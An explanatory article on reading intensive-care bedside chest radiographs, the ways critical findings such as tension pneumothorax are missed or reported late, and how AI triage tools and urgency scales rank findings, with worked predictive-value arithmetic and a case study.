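# Urgent and Non-urgent Findings on Intensive-Care Chest Radiographs, and How AI Triage Ranks Them

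## Bedside chest radiographs and the AI systems that sort them

A bedside chest radiograph is a chest X-ray taken with a mobile machine, usually while the patient lies flat or sits propped up in bed. Intensive-care units rely on it because moving a patient on a ventilator to the radiology department is risky. Most of these films show an abnormality, and a few show one that can kill the patient if nobody acts. AI triage software reorders the queue of films or sends an alert about one, and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor.

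Suppose forty intensive-care films reach a hospital's reading list, the queue of films waiting for a radiologist, at six in the morning. Thirty-eight are abnormal. They show fluid at the base of the lungs, haze from pneumonia or heart failure, or a heart that looks too big, and nearly every film shows a breathing tube, a feeding tube or a line into a large vein. Most of this was there yesterday, and the ward team knows about it. The thirty-first film belongs to a ventilated patient whose left lung has begun to leak air into the space between the lung and the chest wall, which is called a pneumothorax. The ventilator can push more air into that space with every breath. If the pressure there rises enough to impair breathing and circulation, the patient has a tension pneumothorax and needs a needle or drain through the chest wall within minutes. The only sign on the film may be a dark and unusually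 deep corner at the bottom of the left lung.

A radiologist who reads in order of arrival will read thirty other films before this patient's. Software that separates normal films from abnormal ones could move the two normal films to the back of the queue, which would at best move this patient from thirty-first place to twenty-ninth.

### When intensive-care units take them

Intensive-care units take a chest film when a patient arrives, after a doctor puts in a tube or line, when the patient gets worse, and in many hospitals every morning whether or not anything has changed. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) drew on a collection from University Hospital Aachen in Germany that holds 193,556 bedside films of 45,016 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2020, an average of a little over four per patient.

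In the United States, the usual reference on when to order a bedside chest radiograph is *Intensive Care Unit Patients*, from the American College of Radiology, the main professional society of American radiologists. The College's expert panel scores each examination from 1 to 9 for a given clinical situation. The panel also rated chest ultrasound, which ward doctors can do themselves at the bedside.

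| Situation | Bedside film | Chest ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Admission or transfer to intensive care | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate (disagreement) |
| Stable patient, no change | May be appropriate (disagreement) | Usually not appropriate |
| Worsening condition | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate (disagreement) |
| After placement of a support device | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate (disagreement) |
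| After removal of a chest or mediastinal tube | May be appropriate (disagreement) | Usually not appropriate |

"Disagreement" means that the panel members' scores were too far apart, in which case the College enters a 5. The current guidance on stable patients therefore reflects a split panel. Earlier guidance was firmer. The College stopped recommending daily films in 2008 and rated them "usually not appropriate" in 2011 and 2014, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Drop the daily chest x rays for patients in intensive care*. The clinic's own hospitals continued to take daily films and averaged 375 bedside films a day in 2018. *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Intensive Care Unit Patients* (Laroia, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) sets out the panel's reasoning. It describes chest films as overused in stable patients and reports no demonstrated harm from limiting them to patients with a reason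 for one.

The case for the daily film rests on studies from the 1980s and early 1990s that found many silent but important abnormalities. Those studies had no control groups and did not track patient outcomes. Later comparisons of daily with on-demand films found no difference in deaths, time on the ventilator or length of stay. In *Significant changes in the practice of chest radiography*, Tolsma, Rijpstra and colleagues (2014) seem right to caution that those comparisons were small and did not properly count the findings missed because nobody took a film. Even so, their survey of 69 Dutch units found that the share with some routine of daily films fell from 63% in 2006 to 39% in 2013. Nearly all still took a film after inserting a chest drain.

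A larger trial, described in *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* (Larsson, Valadkhani and colleagues, 2026), is under way in 37 Swedish units that admit about 53% of the country's adult intensive-care patients. Each unit switches at a randomly assigned time to allowing a film only when the result would directly affect treatment, as with a suspected pneumothorax or a sudden worsening of breathing. The units also cut back blood tests at the same time, so the trial will not isolate the effect of taking fewer films. The main outcome is death within 30 days, and recruitment was scheduled to end on November 30, 2026.

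This dispute matters for AI triage because the ordering policy determines how rare important findings are. With routine ordering, *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* reports rates of 4–6% for unexpected findings and 2–3% for findings that change treatment. Many of the unexpected findings are minor, such as a slightly misplaced breathing tube. Tolsma and colleagues cite a similar spread from the literature, with minor findings on 30–65% of films and important ones on 2–7%. If a unit stops taking daily films, the remaining films are those taken for a specific reason, and a larger share of them show something serious.

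### Why they are hard to read

For a standard chest film, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and takes a deep breath, and the beam enters through the back from 72 inches (183 cm) away. In intensive care, the detector goes behind the patient's back and the beam enters from the front, often from only 40 inches (102 cm) away, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali et al., 2009). The heart sits toward the front of the chest, so on a bedside film it is farther from the detector and closer to the source. This makes its shadow larger, which can be enough to make a normal heart look enlarged. The magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to heart. A heart 5 cm from the detector on a standing film is enlarged by about 3% (183/178), and one 15 cm from the detector on a bedside film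 by about 17% (102/87).

Lying down also sends blood toward the top of the lungs, which would be abnormal in someone standing. Many patients cannot take or hold a deep breath. Khan and colleagues show two films of one patient taken minutes apart. The center of the chest looks widened and the lung bases look clouded on the shallow breath, but everything looks normal on the deep breath.

Air and fluid around the lungs cause the most difficulty on bedside radiographs. In an upright patient, leaked air rises to the top of the chest and shows as a thin white line with no lung markings beyond it. In a patient lying on their back, it collects at the front and base of the chest, where the beam passes straight through it. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* cites a study of patients lying flat or half upright in which only 22% had the familiar line at the top and side, while 38% had air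 at the front near the heart and 26% had it under the lung. Fluid spreads out behind the lung and shows as a faint veil. Mandić Paulić, Coce and colleagues (2025), in *Chest Radiography in the Intensive Care Unit*, say that it typically becomes visible above about 300 ml, though other estimates run to 500 ml. Digital processing can hide the fluid further, because the machine adjusts each image toward a reference chest and may remove a veil that is equal on both sides.

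Wires, tubing and electrodes also lie over the lungs, and a fold of skin or an oxygen tube can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. Radiographers move aside what they can. Patients who have had a tube or line inserted are the most at risk of the complications a reader is looking for, and their images are also the most cluttered.

Coppola, Pozzi and Chiumello (2026), in *Lung Imaging in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*, report that in critically ill patients with breathing symptoms, the bedside film shows only 40–58% of the lung disease visible on CT and is particularly poor at showing pneumothorax. Software that works from the same film has much the same limit, because although it may detect a faint sign that a tired reader misses, it cannot recover what the exposure did not capture. Comparison with earlier films helps both readers and software, and raises the detection of findings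 by up to 20%, according to *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography*.

### From exposure to action

The radiographer checks the image and its left and right markers, then sends it to the hospital's image archive, from which it reaches the ward almost at once. *Does improved access to diagnostic imaging results reduce hospital length of stay?* describes a Norwegian hospital where, before 2005, clinicians had to walk to the radiology department to see a film. Afterwards, they could open the image anywhere in the building within five minutes.

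The first person to look at a bedside chest film is usually a doctor or nurse on the unit, who knows the patient but has less practice than a radiologist at reading films. Hospital clinicians in Ireland interviewed for *A Qualitative Analysis of the Needs and Experiences of Hospital-based Clinicians* said they often interpret chest films themselves before they get the radiologist's report, which generally comes by the next day. They regard the report as the authoritative reading, and junior staff rely on it most.

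During the day, a radiologist works through the list of films waiting to be read. At night, in teaching hospitals, a radiologist in training usually reads them first and a consultant reviews the cases the next morning, as *Concordance Between Resident and Attending Radiologist in Reporting Pneumothorax* explains. Some hospitals have no routine night reading. WVU Medicine's staff notice *After Hours X-Ray Reads* (2023) says that radiology does not routinely review inpatient films on evenings, nights, weekends or holidays, and that the ward must telephone to get one read. Reordering the list at night does not help in such hospitals, because nobody is reading from it, but an alert sent straight to the ward might.

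The radiologist's report goes into the patient's record, often as a preliminary version followed by a final one. Most films need no further communication, but a written report is too slow for a dangerous finding, so the radiologist phones the unit. According to a summary by NORCAL Group, a medical liability insurer, the American College of Radiology's rule is that radiologists should speed up communication when a finding needs immediate or urgent intervention, such as pneumothorax, free air in the abdomen (pneumoperitoneum) or a significantly misplaced line or tube. The rule also covers a final reading that differs from the preliminary one, since the ward may already have acted on the earlier version. The patient gets a drain or a repositioned tube only after someone on the unit receives the message and believes it.

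Intensive-care units also review films in meetings with a radiologist, a slower route. In the Dutch survey, 72% of units held these meetings daily, though only 28% held them at weekends.

### Three kinds of AI

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a film and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list. When a score passes a threshold, the software flags the film. It can do this minutes after exposure, before anyone has opened the film, so it is well suited to reordering the reading list. But it can't flag findings that aren't on its list. *Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?* (Kvak, Chromcová and colleagues, 2023) studied a classifier for seven findings: collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), consolidation, fluid around the lung, lung lesions, air under the skin, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax. Six of the paper's eight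 authors were from the company behind the product. The list omits free air under the diaphragm and the position of the breathing tube. A tube pushed too far, into the right main airway, can collapse the left lung, and the classifier might then flag atelectasis. But that flag would hardly stand out, because many patients have some atelectasis after heart surgery, and it usually clears within days.

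A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. In radiology, it drafts a report on a new image for a radiologist to check and edit. It can mention anything its training covered, including devices and the upper abdomen. One sample in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) notes a chest tube at the base of the right lung, a small right pneumothorax, no free air under the diaphragm and an enlarged heart. Its summary lists the pneumothorax, fluid with a patch of dense lung, and the enlarged heart, but the format doesn't show how soon anyone should act on them. It is also unclear from the sample whether the pneumothorax is new or is the reason for the tube, because there was no earlier film to compare. The film is a standard one with the beam from behind, an easier case than most in intensive care. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) tested a drafting system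 in a prospective study at several medical centers, with one group using the AI and another for comparison, and scored report quality on a five-point scale. A good draft can save a radiologist time on every film, but to change which film comes first, a hospital needs a further step that turns the draft's wording into a rank.

Language models can sort radiology reports by urgency, using only the text and not the image. The idea predates chatbots. The survey *Deep learning in radiology* (2018) describes a neural network that graded head-scan reports of intensive-care patients on five scales, including overall severity and acute bleeding, and another that separated new from long-standing blood clots in the lungs. A current model can do this kind of sorting from written instructions. Sorting radiologists' reports can't get the films read sooner, but it can move an urgent report to the top of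 a clinician's inbox or catch one that nobody phoned in. Sorting AI drafts can change the order in which radiologists read the films, but the model can't account for findings the draft leaves out.

### How to read the test figures

Sensitivity is the share of films with a finding that the software flags. Specificity is the share of films without one that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which is what the person answering the alerts will notice.

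Take 1,000 films, 20 of which show a finding that needs immediate treatment, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Of the other 980 films it wrongly flags 98. That makes 116 flags with 18 correct, a positive predictive value of about 16%. In general, with p for the share of films that have the finding,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

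If only 10 of the 1,000 films have the finding, 9 of the same software's 108 flags are correct, about 8%. If 100 have it, the figure is 50%. So a vendor's positive predictive value from an emergency department, or from a test set chosen to include many pneumothoraces, is a poor guide to its value in a unit that films every patient every morning. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never flags anything would be right on 980 of the original 1,000 films.

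By the same arithmetic, a normal/abnormal split is nearly useless in intensive care. If 950 of the 1,000 films are abnormal and the software has perfect sensitivity and specificity for "abnormal", it flags 950 films, including all 20 dangerous ones. The chance that a film is dangerous is then 2.1% for flagged films, compared with 2.0% for all films. The 95% figure may be too high for some units, but even at 65%, the top of the range Tolsma and colleagues give for small findings, the chance reaches only 3.1%. In an outpatient clinic where one film in ten is abnormal, a perfect split would raise the chance tenfold, which is why the approach can look good outside intensive care. To bring film thirty-one forward, the software has to rank findings by how soon someone must act on them, from emergent through urgent and actionable non-urgent to not actionable.

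## How critical findings are missed or reach the clinician late

Moving a film that shows a pneumothorax to the front of the reading queue helps the patient only if the queue is delaying treatment. A pneumothorax can also go untreated because every reader misses it, because someone sees it and decides it can wait, or because a correct report never reaches the person who could put in a drain. Reordering the reading list helps with some of these failures, and alerting the ward helps with others.

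| Failure | Reordering the reading list | Alerting the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the finding | Little help, since the reader faces the same faint sign sooner | Helps if the software detects it and someone looks again |
| Someone sees it but underrates it | Helps only if it brings a more experienced reader sooner | Helps only if the software grades severity or compares films |
| The report is correct but late | Helps while somebody is working through the list | Helps at any hour |
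| The report is correct but nobody passes it on | No help | Helps if the software flagged the same finding |

### What there is to miss

*Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* gives figures of 4–6% for unexpected findings on routine films and 2–3% for changes of treatment. It cites no source for them, but they fit two Dutch studies. *The clinical value of daily routine chest radiographs* (Graat, Choi and colleagues, 2005) followed a 28-bed unit in Amsterdam for five months. The ward doctor recorded on the request form which major abnormalities they expected, and a radiologist then went through the same list. Of 2,457 routine films, 5.8% showed a new major abnormality that the doctor had not predicted, and 2.2% led to a change of treatment. *Low value of routine chest radiographs in a mixed medical-surgical ICU* (2007) found 4.4% and 1.9% on 1,780 films. Both studies count films,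 but the review says that 2–3% of *findings* change management, which would make such changes more than ten times rarer than the Dutch studies found. In Amsterdam, more than a third of the films with an unpredicted abnormality led to a change of treatment.

The 2.2% is a minimum. Graat and colleagues did not count treatment for large areas of collapsed lung or severe congestion, because the unit's patients received physiotherapy and diuretics every day anyway. If every film showing these findings had changed treatment, the figure would be 4.8%.

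Fourteen of the Amsterdam films, about one in 175, showed unexpected air around the lung or in the middle of the chest. At that rate, only about one in twenty flags from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct.

Films ordered for a specific reason change treatment far more often than routine films. In preliminary data presented on a poster, Hendrikse, Gratama and Hove reported that 21.3% of films ordered for a specific reason changed treatment, against 2.6% of routine films. A hospital can put the films ordered for a reason first without any AI, and a triage product ought to beat that simple rule before anyone pays for it. Within the routine group, clinical judgment adds little. The Amsterdam doctors predicted the new abnormality on only 3 of the 145 films that showed one, though Graat and colleagues suspect that some of the predictions were little more than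 guesses.

*Lung ultrasound and supine chest X-ray use in modern adult intensive care* cites a meta-analysis of 7,078 patients in which the odds of dying in intensive care stayed almost the same when units stopped taking daily films (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.17). The review incorrectly says that the Amsterdam study found no new major abnormalities.

### Findings nobody sees

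Brooks, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the comparative agreement between chest radiographs and CT scans*, asked 20 doctors from four centers to read the bedside films of 45 intensive-care patients who had also had a chest CT. The readers were consultants and trainees in radiology and intensive care, and none saw the CT. The study scored how well they detected fluid around the lung, collapse of a lobe, and consolidation or atelectasis. Median sensitivity was 43.2% and median specificity was 85.9%. Consultant radiologists were significantly better at detecting fluid, but specificity did not differ by specialty or experience.

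The doctors also disagreed with one another. Brooks and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.295, where 0 means readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree. If each doctor reported fluid on 30% of films, two doctors guessing at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), and a kappa of 0.295 would mean they agreed about 70% of the time. So an AI system that scores well against one doctor's reading of a bedside film may do noticeably worse against another's.

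Other comparisons also found low sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy of chest radiograph and when concomitantly studied lung ultrasound* (2018) pooled ten studies with 543 patients and found a sensitivity of 49% against CT, in the middle of the range that Coppola and colleagues give. *Diagnostic accuracy of portable chest radiograph in mechanically ventilated patients* (2020) used autopsy as the standard and found a sensitivity of 24% and a specificity of 91% for pneumonia. Patients who die and go to autopsy are not typical, so the pneumonia figure may not apply to a whole unit. In the autopsy study, radiologists detected more of the pneumonias than intensive-care doctors did and agreed with one another much more closely.

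Seniority may matter as much as specialty. In a Zurich study described in AuntMinnieEurope's news report *Bedside chest x-rays*, five radiologists and five intensive-care doctors read films of 33 patients, with CT as the reference. Senior doctors in the two specialties were about equally accurate, and the intensive-care residents did worst. With so few readers and patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the senior groups.

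None of these figures separates abnormalities the film did not show from those the reader missed. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* divides readers' errors into three kinds: the reader never looks at the spot, looks but does not notice the abnormality, or notices it but misjudges what it is. Readers notice many true abnormalities in the first few seconds, before they begin a deliberate search.

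A common explanation for missed second findings is that the reader finds one abnormality, feels the question is answered and stops searching. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. It could easily happen in intensive care, where there is nearly always a first finding. The disagreements listed in *Do pediatric intensivists and radiologists concur on the interpretation of chest radiographs?* are consistent with this explanation. In six patients, radiologists found an air leak that the children's intensive-care doctors had not reported. In four of the six, the doctor had reported something else, pneumonia in three cases and fluid in one. This is weak evidence, because air is also harder to see in a lung with pneumonia, and nobody tracked where the doctors looked.

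Tubes and wires could have a similar effect, because a reader who has just traced several lines may feel that the search is over. Among the Zurich readers, every group except the senior radiologists tended to overlook the central lines themselves, and all groups reported more breathing tubes than the patients had.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* tracked where eight residents and medical students looked as they each read 35 bedside films in three ways: writing free text, filling in a blank form, and correcting a form prefilled by an AI model. Average time per film was 88 seconds with free text, 37 with the blank form and 25 with the prefilled one. The number of quick eye movements across the film also fell, from 205 to 123 to 97. Agreement with a panel of six radiologists was about the same for free text and the blank form (kappa 0.58 and 0.60) and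 rose to 0.71 with the prefilled form.

The apparent gain applies only to heart size, congestion, fluid, opacities and atelectasis, the findings on the form. Pneumothorax, free air and tube position were not on it, so we cannot tell from the study whether readers who looked around less also missed more of what the form left out. The AI model alone scored 0.81 on these films, better than the readers who could see its answers, so they must have changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Clinicians on the ward may likewise dismiss correct alerts.

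### When a radiologist corrects the first reading

Three studies from children's units counted how often a radiologist later corrected the intensive-care doctor's first reading.

*Do pediatric intensivists and radiologists concur on the interpretation of chest radiographs?* reports 51 disagreements. In 14 of them the intensive-care doctor had overinterpreted the film, and a chart review found that one of the 51 required a change of treatment. *Discordance in interpretation of chest radiographs between pediatric intensivists and a radiologist* (2010) found 33 errors on 460 films, and correcting them changed the care of three patients. *Discrepancies in Radiograph Interpretation Between Pediatric Radiologists and Pediatric Intensivists* (Fink, Levin and colleagues, 2018) found far more disagreement, on 34.7% of 960 readings, and classed 7.9% of all readings as actionable disagreements. Roughly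 one disagreement in four was therefore actionable, compared with one in eleven and one in 51 in the other two studies.

The gap arises partly because the studies defined significant errors differently. Fink and colleagues counted disagreements about findings on a list of those that call for action, adapted from the American College of Radiology. The other two studies counted disagreements that changed treatment. That method makes errors look milder than they are, because a child who is already on antibiotics gets no new treatment when a radiologist adds pneumonia to the report. Counting by list makes errors look more serious than they are. Anyone comparing a vendor's rate of "clinically significant" errors with published rates needs to know which method the vendor used.

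AuntMinnie's *Pediatric specialists excel reading chest x-rays, but rads are better* describes the three corrections in the 2010 study, which differed greatly in urgency. The first involved a six-year-old with breathing trouble after a transplant of several organs, whose film the intensive-care doctor read as negative. The radiologist saw a rim of free air in the abdomen, and surgeons found and repaired a hole in the small bowel. The second child needed a feeding tube moved, and the third, a teenager recovering from spinal surgery, needed breathing exercises. The first case was emergent, but only 8 of the study's 460 films were normal, so sorting films into normal and abnormal would hardly have moved it up the queue.

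The study's doctors may also have been better than most, because they reviewed films with a radiologist every day. The study counted only the films that its own radiologist had read within 24 hours.

### A pneumothorax that a radiologist first called stable

*Management of a Pneumothorax Found Intraoperatively During Emergent Surgery* (Goddard, Hueniken and colleagues, 2025) describes an 87-year-old man on a ventilator whose windpipe filled with blood clots. Times in the table are measured from the first film in the operating room.

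| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Three days before | The last film in intensive care shows no pneumothorax. |
| Shortly before | Clots block the windpipe and his heart stops. Staff give chest compressions, and his circulation returns after 18 minutes. He goes straight to surgery without a film. |
| 0 hours | The film shows a moderate pneumothorax on the right, 2.3 cm wide at the side. The chest surgeon decides to put in a drain after the operation. |
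| About 1.5 hours | A second film. Radiology reads the pneumothorax as moderate and unchanged, and the operation continues. |
| After surgery | He reaches intensive care. The senior radiologist tells the unit that the second film shows an expanding tension pneumothorax and advises immediate needle decompression. The intensive-care doctor promptly places a chest drain. |
| About 6 hours | A third film shows the drain in place and the tension pneumothorax resolved. |

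Radiology saw and reported the pneumothorax on the first film in the operating room, and the surgeon knew about it but decided to wait. Goddard and colleagues count that decision, which no triage system addresses, as the first mistake, because a ventilator can turn a moderate air leak into a tension pneumothorax.

The reader of the second film saw the air but judged that it had not grown. Some of the patient's measurements were improving, which may have made "unchanged" easier to believe. The carbon dioxide in his blood had fallen from 88.7 to the mid-40s within twenty minutes of the first test. But he was still hard to ventilate, and his oxygen stayed low. The corrected reading arrived at some point in the four and a half hours between the second film and the third.

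A classifier that detects only whether a pneumothorax is present would have flagged both films, but the second flag would have given the surgical team no new information. Useful triage would have required either software that measured the pneumothorax on each film and reported the change, or a rule that sent any repeat film of an undrained pneumothorax on a ventilated patient straight to a senior radiologist. Even a perfect measurement would have been limited, because a flat film shows the size of an air pocket much better than the pressure inside it.

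Goddard and colleagues think the surgeon would probably have agreed to a drain at once if the first reading had been right. This is a reasonable guess. The patient recovered fully, so the case cannot show what harm the delay might have caused.

### Reports that come too late

Reordering can help here, and the Aachen reading times suggest how much. At 88 seconds a film, a radiologist takes 44 minutes to read the thirty films ahead of the thirty-first. With a prefilled form, at 25 seconds a film, this takes about 12 minutes. Reading is slower in real reading rooms than in a laboratory. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* cites an academic practice where the radiologist on call got a phone call every three to ten minutes. Reordering can save at most the time a film waits in the queue, so faster reading reduces the possible saving.

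The longer delays occur during hours when nobody reads the films. In the Amsterdam unit, staff took the films between eight and nine and the radiologist reviewed them with the team at ten, so an emergent finding could wait up to two hours if no doctor spotted it first. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) describes a similar gap overnight for emergency films in many hospitals. *Chest X-ray interpretation in UK intensive care units* (2015) surveyed 146 units, and 55% replied. In about a third of the units that replied, only intensive-care staff reported the films, and more than half of the respondents described different arrangements out of hours.

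When a trainee reads first, a correct final report can also come late. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) reported that emergency doctors at a Toronto hospital flagged 28 readings as significantly wrong over six months, out of 18,185 images. The senior radiologist's correction came after a median of 4.8 hours, and after 48.4 hours in the slowest case. The true number of errors was probably higher, since only those an emergency doctor noticed were counted. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found changes that would alter management in 5.6% of 993 CT and MRI scans read at night. These scans show more detail than a bedside film, but the finding illustrates how important the second reading can be. Triage software could reorder the senior radiologist's morning list, putting first the films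 where its own reading and the trainee's differ on an emergent finding.

### Reports that nobody passes on

In Toronto, 19 of the 28 patients had left the emergency department by the time the correction came. In intensive care, the patient is still there when a late correction comes, but it has to reach whoever is looking after them on that shift.

In the first year of the study reported in *Low value of routine chest radiographs in a mixed medical-surgical ICU*, ward doctors could not see the findings on routine films and depended entirely on the radiologist to report them. The radiologist contacted them only when a film showed one of a fixed set of major abnormalities. The study's percentages imply that this happened for about 78 of 1,780 films, and that about 34 of those changed treatment. More than four in ten messages therefore changed treatment, which is a useful benchmark for an AI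 alert. An alert that is right one time in twenty would give the same doctors far more false alarms.

Software that sorts reports can help here only if someone has written a report. In the UK survey, radiologists produced written reports in 71.7% of cases, and intensive-care staff produced them in only 54.5% of cases when they did the reporting. If ward staff keep their reading to themselves or only mention it at handover, an alert has to be based on the image itself.

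## Defining the urgency classes

The names emergent, urgent, actionable non-urgent and not actionable come from instructions that researchers wrote for radiologists grading mistakes in AI-written reports. In *ReFiSco*, Tian, Hartung and colleagues (2023) took 60 frontal chest films from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of films and their reports. They paired each film with one report, picked at random from the hospital's own and two written by AI models, and showed the pair to four practicing radiologists. Without knowing the report's source, the radiologists corrected it line by line and graded every correction. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) used the same grades on reports for another 100 studies and printed a version of the instructions, which tell the grader to bear in mind that these were intensive-care patients.

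| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Somebody has to intervene at once, and the patient's health depends heavily on it | Tension pneumothorax or free air in the abdomen, missed or wrongly reported; a badly misplaced breathing tube |
| Urgent | Somebody has to act soon, though not at once; without action the patient may get worse and probably come to harm | A missed pneumonia; a slightly misplaced breathing tube; fluid around the lung reported in the wrong place |
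| Actionable non-urgent | Nothing needs doing in the short term, but ignoring the finding could affect the patient's health | A lung nodule that needs follow-up; signs of emphysema |
| Not actionable | Unlikely to change the patient's care | An old rib fracture; calling a patch "stable" with no earlier film to compare |

Much of the intensive-care scale's wording resembles the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, which sets out when to speed up a report. The College puts findings that need immediate or urgent intervention in a single group, which the intensive-care scale splits in two. Triage needs the split because a system that puts a tension pneumothorax and a pneumonia in the same class cannot rank one film ahead of the other.

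The examples do not always fit the definitions. In one, the AI report on a trauma patient mentioned an enlarged heart and a strip of collapsed lung on the left. The corrected report describes a dense patch at the bottom of the right lung that could be pneumonia, inhaled stomach contents or bruising. The correction is graded "actionable non-urgent", although the scale lists a missed pneumonia as urgent.

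### What other scales call the same classes

The intensive-care scale gives no times, but a work group of the American College of Radiology does. In *Actionable findings and the role of IT support*, Larson and colleagues (2014) sort findings by whether the clinician has to hear of them and decide within minutes (category 1), hours (category 2) or days (category 3). NORCAL Group gives bleeding inside the skull as an example of category 1, pneumonia as category 2 and a probable cancer that is not immediately dangerous as category 3. A category 1 finding requires a conversation with the clinician, while a message may be enough for category 2 if the radiologist makes sure that it arrived and that somebody acted on it.

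Accreditation rules let each hospital define its own urgency classes. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which American hospitals seeking its accreditation have had to meet since January 2026, require each hospital to define in writing its "critical results", who reports and receives them, and what delay is acceptable. The hospital must also check whether it keeps to that delay. Local policies differ considerably. The UAB Department of Radiology's *Policy for Communication of Critical Findings*, from a university hospital in Alabama, has a single critical class for findings that need "urgent or emergent clinical attention" and allows 60 minutes to contact the ward.

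British guidance is looser still. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) explains that the Royal College of Radiologists' 2018 standards set no urgency classes and tell radiologists to follow local arrangements for alerting clinicians. In 2022 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges named three kinds of report that need an alert: unexpected cancer, critical findings and significant additions to an earlier report. These categories describe the alert's content but give little idea of how quickly it must reach the clinician.

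Two research groups working on AI reports have written their own scales. Hardy, Kim and colleagues (*ReXTrust*, 2024) built a detector for false statements in AI reports and used the language model GPT-4o to sort the statements by severity. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (*CRIMSON*, 2026) score an AI report against a radiologist's and weight each finding by its class. They adapted their scale from the ReFiSco scale, with advice from chest radiologists.

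| Scale | Emergent | Urgent | Actionable non-urgent | Not actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Emergent | Urgent | Actionable nonurgent | Not actionable |
| Larson and colleagues | Category 1, minutes | Category 2, hours | Category 3, days | No category |
| Joint Commission | Critical, as the hospital defines it | Critical, if the hospital says so | No class | No class |
| Royal College of Radiologists | No class | No class | No class | No class |
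| Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Critical findings | No separate class | Unexpected cancer | No class |
| Hardy and colleagues | Emergency | Emergency | Non-emergency but actionable | Clinically insignificant |
| Baharoon and colleagues | Urgent | Actionable non-urgent | Actionable non-urgent | Not actionable, or expected/benign |

CRIMSON and the intensive-care scale define "urgent" differently. In CRIMSON, an urgent finding is one that needs immediate intervention or threatens life, such as tension pneumothorax. The intensive-care scale classes such findings as emergent and uses "urgent" for the next class down.

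### Where the scales disagree about pneumonia

Papers also differ in how urgent they rate similar findings. Huang and colleagues list a missed pneumonia as urgent, in line with the American College's "within hours". Baharoon and colleagues list consolidation, the dense patch that pneumonia usually causes on a film, as actionable non-urgent, in the same class as lung nodules. The two entries do not match exactly, because consolidation can also be blood or inhaled fluid, but a radiologist often cannot tell pneumonia, blood and inhaled fluid apart on a bedside film. CRIMSON is meant for chest films in general, but on a ventilated patient, a new consolidation may mean starting antibiotics the same day, while a nodule can usually wait until the patient has left intensive care.

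Sources disagree just as much about how to classify pneumothorax without tension. The intensive-care scale classes pneumothorax as emergent only when it is under tension. According to Visser, de Vries and Kors (2020), in *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports*, the American College's scheme puts an ordinary pneumothorax in category 2. Hardy and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat any pneumothorax as an emergency.

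A system trained on one urgency scale and judged by another can score very badly even if it makes no mistakes by the scale it learned. Suppose 20 of a unit's 1,000 films show an emergent finding and another 150 show an urgent one, mostly pneumonia. Two programs sort the films perfectly, one by the intensive-care scale and one by CRIMSON's, and the hospital sets both to flag anything "urgent" or higher.

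The intensive-care program flags 170 films, of which 20 are urgent by CRIMSON's definition, a positive predictive value of 12%. The CRIMSON program flags 20 of the 170 films that the intensive-care scale rates urgent or worse, a sensitivity of 12%. Testers who made these comparisons would probably reject both programs.

A hospital can turn intensive-care labels into CRIMSON's by merging the urgent and actionable non-urgent classes. Converting CRIMSON's labels into intensive-care labels would require someone to go through the reports again, because CRIMSON gives a pneumonia and a nodule the same label. Anyone paying radiologists to label films should therefore use the scale with more classes at the urgent end, even if the first product they test needs fewer.

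### Urgent findings and harmful mistakes

The intensive-care definitions describe findings, but most of the examples describe mistakes. This makes little difference for a tension pneumothorax. The patient needs treatment at once and may die if a reader misses it, and a false report may lead a doctor to push a needle into a healthy chest. With other findings, it is easy to confuse three separate things: how soon someone has to act, how much harm a miss does, and how much harm a false report does.

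A correctly placed breathing tube needs no action, and leaving it out of the report does little harm. But if a report describes the tube as correctly placed when it has slipped into the right main airway, the mistake is emergent, because it gives the ward a reason not to check the tube. Huang and colleagues grade several false reports this way in their worked examples. Reporting a feeding tube that does not exist is actionable non-urgent. So is reporting an enlarged heart when the heart is normal, since it may lead to unnecessary tests. Wrongly reporting fluid in the lungs is urgent, because the ward might start diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid.

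Hardy and colleagues go furthest in grading a statement by how serious an error in it would be, rather than by the finding it reports. Their instructions grade a negative statement as if the finding were present, so "there is no pneumothorax" counts as an emergency. This suits a tool that looks for the sentences that would be most dangerous if false. It would not work for a triage system that sorts draft reports, because a great many chest reports contain that sentence and all of them would go to the top.

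The order of the reading list should follow how soon somebody has to act. The harms matter when a hospital decides how sure the software must be before it sends an alert. Let p be the probability that the finding is present, M the harm of missing it and F the harm of a false alarm. Sending the alert is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

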